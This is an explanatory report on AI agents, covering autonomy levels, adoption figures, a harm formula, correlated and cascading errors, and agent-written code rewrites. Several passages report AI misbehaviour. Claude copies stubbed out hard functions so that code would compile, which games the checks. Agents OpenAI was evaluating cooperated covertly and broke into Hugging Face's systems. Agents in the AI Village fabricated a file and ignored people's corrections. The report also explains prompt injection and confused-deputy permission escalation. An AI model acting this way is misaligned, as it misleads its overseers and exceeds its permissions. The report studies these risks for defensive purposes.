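# AI agents: the combined risk of fast deployment, growing autonomy and technical limits

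## What AI agents are and how fast their use and autonomy have grown

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, using tools and acting on the results. The tools are other software, such as a web browser, a calendar, a payment form or a program that runs code. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2024, companies have released agents for shopping, office work and programming at a growing rate, and have let them do more without asking anyone first. The agents still make errors that nobody can rule out. Regulators and researchers now consider these facts together, but disagree about whether to deploy agents widely now, give them more autonomy gradually, or withhold high autonomy altogether.

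The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and shows that it extends to the leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model that directs its own process and chooses its own tools. A fixed script that buys the same train ticket every Monday would arguably be an agent by OpenAI's definition, but not by Anthropic's.

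### The agent loop

Suppose a person asks an agent for a return flight from Manchester to Lisbon on the first weekend in March, for under £200 and leaving no earlier than eight in the morning. The language model first writes a short plan. Then, instead of answering as a chatbot would, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and an input for it, such as an airline's page to open and the dates to enter. The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result (the text of the page, or a picture of it) to the model's input. On the second pass, that input includes a list of fares, and the model requests a filter by price. On the third, it rejects the cheapest flight because it leaves at 6.40. This cycle of planning, acting and observing continues, through seat choices and pop-up windows, until the model writes a closing message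 instead of another request. The scaffold can also halt the cycle earlier if a rule requires a person's consent, for example before payment.

Given the same request, a chatbot would list some flights and leave the person to book one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas an agent can cause it directly. ChatGPT now answers questions and takes actions on websites from the same text box, and users may not foresee which request will trigger an action with real consequences.

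For their own catalogue, Staufer and colleagues drew the line with a practical test. A system counted as an agent only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, choose among its tools, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. (They add that words like "choose" are shorthand for computation here and imply no intention or consciousness.)

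### Capability, reliability, autonomy and reach

Capability is being able to do a task at all, while reliability is doing it consistently, across repeated runs and changed conditions. The travel agent is capable if it can book the right flight, but to be reliable it must do so every time, including after the airline redesigns its page. A common measure of progress, the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. It measures capability rather than reliability, since few travellers would accept a booking agent that got only half its bookings right.

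Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person approving or intervening. An AI travel agent that pays for a flight and forwards the receipt without asking has much more autonomy than one that shows three flights and waits for the user to choose. Reach is how many people, systems and decisions agents can affect, which depends on how many agents there are and what they have permission to do. It grows when a travel company runs the same agent for a million customers, or when a single customer gives an agent a card number and an email password.

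Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a deliberate choice by its developer, not simply a result of greater capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act that comes with tools. An agent that works through sums in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. Giving an agent a browser, a file system and a code editor increases its agency, but it still has less autonomy than the calculator agent if it keeps stopping for feedback.

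### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, each named after the role it leaves to the user. Such scales have a long history in engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels in its scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for undersea remote control. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

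Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels of autonomy with an example in which only autonomy varies. At every level, the same agent, with the same model and tools, receives the same request to help the user work out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
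| L1 | Operator | Suggests search queries, summarises a report at the click of a button, completes code as the user types | Plans the work and directs every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Can edit the agent's work or take over any task |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the research, and asks which literature to explore further and whether its references look sound | Can pause the agent, comment and request changes |
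| L4 | Approver | Picks its own sources and datasets, and stops for a login, an access key or a sign-off on the report's format | Approves or rejects at particular points |
| L5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report, changing its plan whenever it meets an obstacle | Can read the activity log and switch everything off |

The user has less control at each level down the table. At L3 the user may be unable to take over the work, and at L5 the user cannot refuse any action. The difference between L3 and L4 is harder to see. When deciding on the report's format, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues associate L1 with "copilot" tools such as Microsoft's, and they place OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, at L2 despite its name.

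They match the levels to different kinds of work rather than ranking them from worse to better. L1 suits expert work where errors have serious consequences and someone has to answer for them, while L4 suits tasks with many minor decisions. They argue that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most settings, because simple errors compound over many steps when no one intervenes. L5 can still make sense in a sealed environment, or where the material is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

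An agent's autonomy level also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. For example, an L5 agent might be able to earn money by itself, while an L4 agent can do so only after a person approves. The L4 agent would appear safer in a test of whether each agent succeeds alone. But Feng and colleagues note that the two carry similar risks if the L4 agent needs only one simple approval.

Their method for measuring an agent's level starts with an evaluator running the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it falls short, a person adds the kind of help typical of L4, then of L3, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. This measures how little help the agent needs, which depends heavily on capability, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the developer chooses the agent's autonomy. The best reading is probably that the test finds the highest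 level at which the agent still works well enough, and that the developer then picks a level above or below it, with the higher choice being the worrying one.

### What was on the market at the end of 2025

Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, compiled the Index, which records the levels of autonomy at which companies sell agents. From 95 candidates, the team kept 30 general-purpose products that were open to the public, usable without programming skills, and either drew heavy public interest or came from a major developer. Seven team members filled in 45 fields for each product, such as the underlying model, the approvals it asks for and the safety tests its developer reports. They used public documents, demonstrations and trial accounts, and did not test the agents' behaviour. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied at all, and just four of the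 30 sent substantive comments. The cutoff was 31 December 2025, so the Index does not cover 2026 releases.

Developers launched or substantially updated 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 or 2025. More than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

Autonomy varied with the kind of product. The 12 chat applications generally worked at L1 to L3, with the model taking one set of actions and then waiting for the next message, although some had modes that went higher. The five browser agents, which click, scroll and fill in forms on live websites, worked at L4 to L5. Users of two of them, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from the company Browser Use, could not take part once a task was under way. The remaining 13 were enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for work such as sales or IT support. Staff design the agent at L1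 or L2, with some help from the platform, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a record changes.

The team looked more closely at three products, whose differences matter for the flight to Lisbon. ChatGPT Agent, at L2 to L4, required the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Comet did not require this approval and proceeded once the user had started it. HubSpot's Breeze, an enterprise platform, required approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers could work in the background without it. For four of the 30 agents, the team found no documented way to stop them, even though they ran autonomously.

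*Further Details*, a summary on the AI Agent Index's website, states that autonomy levels are rising in parallel with releases. This is plausible, but the Index supports it only indirectly. The 2024 edition had different inclusion criteria, and only nine of its fields were kept unchanged, so autonomy levels cannot be compared directly between editions. The Index also excludes systems below L2, so it cannot show how common high autonomy is among AI products overall. It does show that agents at L4 and L5 were generally available by the end of 2025, and that most of the products it lists had gained their agent features, or a major extension of them, within the previous two years.

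Thirteen of the 30 agents showed what the team calls frontier levels of autonomy. Developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those 13: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many developers instead report on the underlying language model. Leon Staufer, the lead author, objects in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviour emerges from "the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". A model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently when it has a browser and a stored password. The team found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23.

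These counts cover only what companies have disclosed. Readers of public documents can't tell a company that tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private from one that never tested. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give the agent is in much the same position either way, with no published results to rely on.

Outside China, almost all the agents in the Index relied on three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini), so the 30 products amount to far fewer independent systems.

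### How many organisations use agents

Official statistics mostly count businesses that use AI of any kind. In the United States, the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The UK's Office for National Statistics put the share at about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. Neither figure separates agents from other AI. The British survey has categories such as language models, image processing and robotics, but none for agents.

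In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses reported using AI over the previous year, three times the share in 2024. Of those, 28.2% used "virtual agents or chat bots", or about 5% of all businesses. This figure can't be used to estimate agent use because the category combines agents with chatbots.

The best government figure on agents alone comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, the least common type, which works out to about 1% of businesses. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, before much of the growth that the Index records, so the figure is surely too low for late 2026.

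Private surveys give far higher numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

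McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, though such organisations are a tiny fraction of all businesses. "Scaling" was the most advanced stage in the survey, after experimenting and piloting, and respondents judged for themselves whether use had gone past a pilot. An organisation counted as scaling if it did so in just one function, and the shares within any single function are much smaller: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey also advises companies on AI, and Staufer and colleagues, citing an earlier edition of the survey, warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

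The figures of one in a hundred and 40% therefore conflict less than they appear to. ONS describes the same effect for AI in general. In surveys of senior executives, 78% of American firms and 71% of British firms report using some form of AI, which is several times the official American rate and about double the official British rate. Business surveys can also miss use. DSIT's interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, and could not pick up tools that employees had adopted on their own. The evidence suggests that large companies have moved quickly, but that most businesses have not yet put an agent to serious use.

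The sector figures cover AI as a whole and show that use varies widely by industry. In Britain, 58% of information and communication businesses use AI, compared with 13% in construction. In Canada, use is highest in information and cultural industries, at 42.3%, with finance close behind, and lowest in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, at 4.5%. Businesses that use AI often make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau questionnaire and found that 57% of firms using AI applied it in only one to three business functions. Among British businesses with ten or more staff that use AI, only 10% said they used it extensively.

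### Coding agents

Software is the main exception to this shallowness. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, which write, run and fix programs. At large organisations, the share was 31%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. It also reports that people who use Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

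Anthropic's researchers analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. They had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. This looks like L2 or L3 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, well below the level of browser agents.

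Autonomy also varied with the user, even within the same product running the same model. An instruction from someone who appeared to be an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and this gap appeared in every kind of work. This is one reason a single autonomy level describes any agent only roughly.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. People were increasingly using coding agents for work other than coding and on systems already in service, where a mistake can spread further than it does in a draft.

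These findings come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and rely on a model's reading of transcripts that the company concedes are hard to check at scale. The largest gap concerns autonomy, because the study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. It leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity but cannot yet measure. The average level of autonomy is therefore probably higher than these figures suggest.

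## Why technical limits, autonomy and reach are riskier together

An agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does so only when a person acts on its output. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene before a mistake has consequences.

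The combined risk would matter little if agents rarely failed. Bengio and colleagues find that better training and access to tools make failures less likely, but that no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical work requires. Developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, predict how it will fail, or show that a particular failure won't happen.

AI systems have become more reliable since January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that companies have deployed many more of them as a result. Greater reliability doesn't guarantee less harm, because although each agent makes fewer mistakes, there are more agents, and users have more reason to leave them unsupervised. An error rate that is tolerable in a thousand closely supervised agents may cause too much harm in ten thousand unsupervised ones.

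### Expected harm

A rough formula makes the combination explicit:

*expected daily harm = agents × actions per agent × error rate × share of errors not caught × average damage*

"Expected" means averaged over many days, and the error rate counts only harmful errors. Technical limits determine that rate. Autonomy mainly affects the share of errors not caught, since an L5 agent never waits for anyone to check its work. It also raises the number of actions, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask acts more often. Reach determines the number of agents and much of the average damage, since an agent with wider permissions can break more. Because the factors multiply, a rise in one can cancel out a fall in another.

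In an invented example, companies first run 1,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day. One action in 1,000 is a harmful error, and people or software catch 90% of those errors in time. Later, companies run 10,000 agents that each make half as many errors per action, but they supervise the agents less closely and catch only 60% of the errors in time.

The agents also do useful work, so suppose each action earns $1. An uncaught error usually costs $1,000, but one in 10,000 costs $50 million, perhaps because an agent wiped a large company's records. These rare disasters add $5,000 to the expected cost of each uncaught error.

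| Invented figures, per day | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful errors | 100 | 500 |
| Uncaught errors | 10 | 200 |
| Earnings | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ordinary damage | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Rare disasters, averaged | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Net result | about +$40,000 | about −$200,000 |
| Net result without rare disasters | about +$90,000 | about +$800,000 |

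Each agent now makes half as many errors per action, but the number of uncaught errors has risen twentyfold. Ten times as many agents would make ten times as many errors at the old rate, and halving the rate reduces that to five times as many. Weaker supervision then multiplies the uncaught errors by four, because a drop in the catch rate from 90% to 60% raises the share that slip through from 10% to 40%.

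The larger fleet loses money only because of rare disasters, and its owners may not see one for some time. With 200 uncaught errors a day, a disaster happens every 50 days on average, so a given month has about a 55% chance of passing without one. During such a month, the owners could accurately report a gain of $800,000 a day. At the earlier scale, a disaster happens about once in 1,000 days, so a first year without one is more likely than not. A good record over months is therefore useful evidence about ordinary errors but poor evidence about the worst ones.

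Adding agents multiplies the gain or loss on each action but cannot by itself turn a gain into a loss. Each action earns $1, while the expected damage per action rises from 60 cents at first to $1.20 later. If supervision had kept catching 90% of errors, the damage would have fallen to 30 cents an action, and the larger fleet would have gained about $700,000 a day. The larger fleet would break even if supervision caught two-thirds of errors.

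The result also depends heavily on what share of uncaught errors are disastrous, which nobody knows. If it were one in 20,000 rather than one in 10,000, the larger fleet would gain about $300,000 a day. Researchers have measured how often agents fail at many tasks, but the frequency and cost of the worst failures are still largely guesswork. Two people could therefore agree on every measured error rate and still disagree about whether to deploy the same agents.

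### What the formula omits

The calculation treats gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. In practice, the companies might earn the $1,000,000 while their customers, or strangers, bear the losses from the disaster. A company that bears only the ordinary damage has a strong incentive to keep expanding. The formula also assigns a dollar value to losses that money can't make up for, such as the exposure of someone's medical history.

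Judging agents only by their own errors is also unfair, because the people who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too. Deployment decisions should compare the two sets of errors. An agent that causes harm every week may still be better than an overworked office that causes more.

The factors also affect one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's industry department commissioned from the research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how supervision gets worse as the number of agents grows. Reviewers who face more decisions than they can examine start to trust the output and approve requests by reflex. The falling catch rate in the example could therefore be a result of the growing number of agents.

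Finally, an average doesn't show how errors are distributed over time. Two hundred uncaught errors every day and 20,000 on one day in every hundred give the same average. A repair team that can fix 200 errors a day would keep up with the steady flow, but 20,000 in one day would overwhelm it. Whether agents' errors come one at a time or all at once depends largely on how faults spread.

### Many agents with the same fault

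The simplest route is correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, tool or supplier. Suppose a developer updates a model, and the new version sometimes reads 3/4 as 3 April when the sender meant 4 March. Every agent that runs on the model then has the same fault. Agents that book travel choose the wrong day, agents that make payments pay late, and an agent checking their work may miss the error because it misreads the date the same way. Many products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so such a fault could affect customers of many otherwise unrelated companies.

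Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern holds, agents will make fewer errors as they improve, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors will be shared.

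The same researchers simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job. Each employer used a randomly picked model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had chosen interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the effect of shared error. But if one model misjudges an applicant, the next employer's model may make the same mistake.

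Forecasting experiments give similar results. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the errors of *N* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, that is 10 ÷ 7.1, or about 1.4. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

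*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation would appear even among independent forecasters, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any measure of excess agreement depends on assumptions about how independent models would behave and on which models and questions are included, so the exact amount of overlap is open to dispute. These experiments tested answers and forecasts, and agents at work may differ. The results still give good reason not to treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

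### Errors passed from agent to agent

A fault in one agent can also affect agents that don't have it. One agent makes a mistake and passes the result to another, which treats it as fact, builds on it and passes on its own result. By the third or fourth step, the original mistake may be hard to find because every later step follows logically from it.

A wrong message from another model can mislead an agent even when the agent has the evidence to answer correctly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, the evidence needed to answer it, and a message from another model. They then compared its answers with those it gave when they hid the message. Of the questions the model answered correctly without the message, it got 11.1% wrong with it. The highest rate for any combination of model and task was 32%. In 77 of the 82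 reversals the researchers examined, the model had adopted the wrong answer given in the message.

Several obvious remedies failed. Labelling the message as unverified made no clear difference, nor did an instruction to put the evidence first. Letting the model answer before it saw the message didn't protect the correct answer either. Blocking all messages would do harm, because they often help. When the other model was right, removing its message cut accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Using a detector to block only bad messages helps if more than about 66% of the messages it flags are actually bad on one task, and more than about 94% on another. The problem was less common when senders were more accurate, but it still occurred.

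Gong and colleagues studied a single handover, and many of their tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. In a longer chain, an error has more chances to spread but also more chances to be caught. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found that a single false statement planted in a group of agents could lead to widespread failure. They then added software that traced the sources of claims in the agents' messages, and it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A group's reliability therefore depends on its design as well as on the quality of its agents.

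Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real and searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The error spread even though the agents ran on different companies' models.

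Groups of agents do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 arrangements of agents on six kinds of task, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task with steps that had to be done in order, a group without coordination did 70% worse than a single agent.

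By the same study's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold in groups of agents that worked separately, against 4.4-fold where a coordinator checked their work. The separate agents exchanged no messages, so the larger figure reflects mistakes that nobody corrected rather than mistakes passed along. Their average success rate was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for single agents, a far smaller difference than the 17.2-fold figure might suggest. Error growth no longer predicted performance once other features of the groups were accounted for. The 17.2-fold figure supports having a central check, but it is not a higher error rate to use in the formula.

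### Excessive permissions and planted instructions

The damage an error does depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Imagine that two agents at a travel company run on the same model, and both mistake a delayed flight for a cancelled one. The first can only read bookings, and it sends a staff member an incorrect note. The second can change any booking and issue refunds, and it rebooks 300 passengers. This creates a day's work for the airline.

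Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how severe a loss of human control could be: the importance of the systems it deals with, what it can reach, and what it has authority to do. The same features affect how severe ordinary mistakes can be. Deployers can act on them straight away, since restricting a permission doesn't require a better model.

Permissions are harder to enforce when agents delegate. An agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds may ask one that is, and the second may comply because it treats the request as properly authorised. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the authority its task needs and checking that authority again at every sensitive action, since a single check at the start doesn't cover later steps.

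Attackers can deliberately exploit the same weakness through prompt injection. They plant text in material an agent will read, such as a web page, email or shared document, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. This happens because, in the agent loop, the user's request and the outside material both reach the language model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which to obey. Bengio and colleagues point out that such attacks are particularly hard to prevent because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

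One planted instruction can affect every agent that reads it, and an agent that follows it may pass it on in its own messages. The attacker can also use whatever permissions that agent has. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts to inject such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't show how many succeeded. Filters can remove some planted instructions, and a developer can have one agent read untrusted pages and reserve the power to act for another that never sees them.

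Prompt injection also makes the formula's error rate less reliable. Developers can estimate the frequency of ordinary errors by testing, but an attacker looks for the inputs that make an agent fail and then repeats them. An agent that rarely fails in normal use may still fail often under attack.

### Failures between organisations

A company that runs all the agents involved can stop them, inspect their records and change their permissions. Reid and colleagues argue that this power shrinks as agents begin to deal with other organisations' agents, and they divide deployments into three tiers according to the rules the agents share.

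Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer uses several to process claims. Under "federated governance", several organisations follow shared rules, such as those of an online marketplace. In "open environments", such as the public internet, agents interact without a common authority over them. Each setting adds risks to those of the one before. An insurer's agents can pass errors to one another, agents in a marketplace can also misread another company's terms, and agents on the open internet may also be unable to identify the other party.

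In one of the framework's examples, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server equipment. During several days of negotiation, the company realizes it meant to allow $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the order were inside one company, a manager could cancel it. Here the seller has a deal and may already be shipping the goods, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have made its agent check again before committing, but only the marketplace can provide a cooling-off period for all purchases.

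Companies can also change tier without meaning to. A firm may build an agent to answer human customers, then find that some customers are using agents of their own, when it has only tested how its agent deals with people.

Some failures at this scale involve no error by any individual agent. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all notice a small price cut by one energy supplier and switch their users to it at the same time. The supplier responds by raising its price, and the agents all switch again. Each agent has found its user the best deal available, but together they have made the market unstable. The formula would put the harm at zero, because it counts only errors.

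Reid and colleagues treat risk in the usual way, as a combination of how likely a failure is and how serious its consequences would be, and they leave deployers to decide which precautions are worth taking. Their framework is useful mainly for identifying who could act on a given failure. They don't estimate how often each failure happens, and many of their proposed remedies for open environments depend on shared systems, such as trusted identities for agents, that barely exist yet.

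### How much evidence there is

Most of the evidence on faults that spread between agents comes from experiments. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cautioned that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", although they expected the risks to grow as groups of agents became more common. The evidence may be limited partly because few such groups existed. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that businesses rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, except in coding tools that divide a job among several agents.

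A serious case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a summary of its findings on the attack, the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and national borders, and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the Safety Report, so the two bodies' judgements are not fully independent.

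The attack is strong evidence that a failure inside one organisation can harm another. It is weaker evidence about the more ordinary faults described here, because it involved agents working together during a developer's evaluation, rather than a mistake passing unnoticed through a commercial system. Such mistakes may be rare, or companies may be finding them internally and not disclosing them. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain the dramatic cases, and that companies have reputational reasons not to report the rest.

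## The case for deploying agents widely now

People who favour wide deployment accept that agents make errors, but they argue that waiting for safer agents means going without the useful work agents do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In slides with the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan summarises their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and diffusion is the spread of a technology through society.

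By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. A few months later, they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean "mundane or predictable". They are more cautious about autonomy than about widespread use. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and they warn that letting it complete ever larger tasks from start to finish would make it harder to understand and control. Their argument therefore supports wide deployment much better than it supports L5 autonomy.

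### Years of programming in weeks

The clearest gains so far are in software. Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, catches many of those mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), estimates that converting its 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. They would never have done the conversion that way, because they could not have fixed bugs or added features during that year.

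In May 2026, agents rewrote the Zig code in Rust in 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude, Anthropic's model, working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code. Two others saw only the resulting changes and were told to assume the code was wrong and find out why. Another copy applied the corrections.

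Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems, and he found many. Copies that shared a folder undid one another's work. Others got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. Bun's existing tests determined when the job was finished. They make over a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in.

The model's work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for developers. The new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version. The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One appeared only in the version that users receive, because Claude had translated a line in which a check also did necessary work. That kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program,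 but its closest Rust equivalent is left out of the release version, so the work silently stopped for users.

GitHub also used agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the rewrite, which produced 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, "wasn't affordable before agents". Engineer's Codex (2026), a newsletter, reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that, by Toub's own accounting, the project took about $120,000 in model spending and roughly three weeks of his time. He estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The agents replaced one component at a time, in 128 changes, and Downie (2026) notes in *Making the migration affordable* that GitHub's existing tests ran against the new code throughout.

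GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) says that is true only "in a narrow sense", because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the software that connects it to other programs. No human read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version ran 3 to 6 times faster in its ordinary mode and 6 to 21 times faster in a mode that users must switch on.

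Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and Toub for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so both were reporting on their employers' products. Their figures for the human alternative are estimates by people who know the code well, and could easily be off by half without changing the conclusion. The kind of work is a bigger limitation, because rewriting suits agents unusually well. As Engineer's Codex points out, the old program specifies exactly what the new one should do. A new product has no such specification, and even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss the old program's undocumented behavior.

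Microsoft's trial of Copilot's coding agent gives a better idea of ordinary results because its results include failures. The trial began in May 2025 on the core of .NET, a platform that many other programs run on. According to *Ten months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*, daily.dev's short summary, the agent proposed 878 changes and the team accepted 535. The reported success rate is 67.9%, which presumably leaves out proposals still awaiting a decision. The rate was 84.7% for cleaning up old code but only 54.5% for making code faster, and the agent struggled with questions of overall design.

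An agent that fails almost a third of the time would be useless for booking flights unsupervised, but on the .NET team a failure took some of a reviewer's time, and two-thirds of the proposals were useful. This is a good argument for using imperfect agents wherever someone checks the work before it takes effect. People can only check so much, though, and reviewing code replaced writing it as the team's bottleneck.

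### Gains outside software

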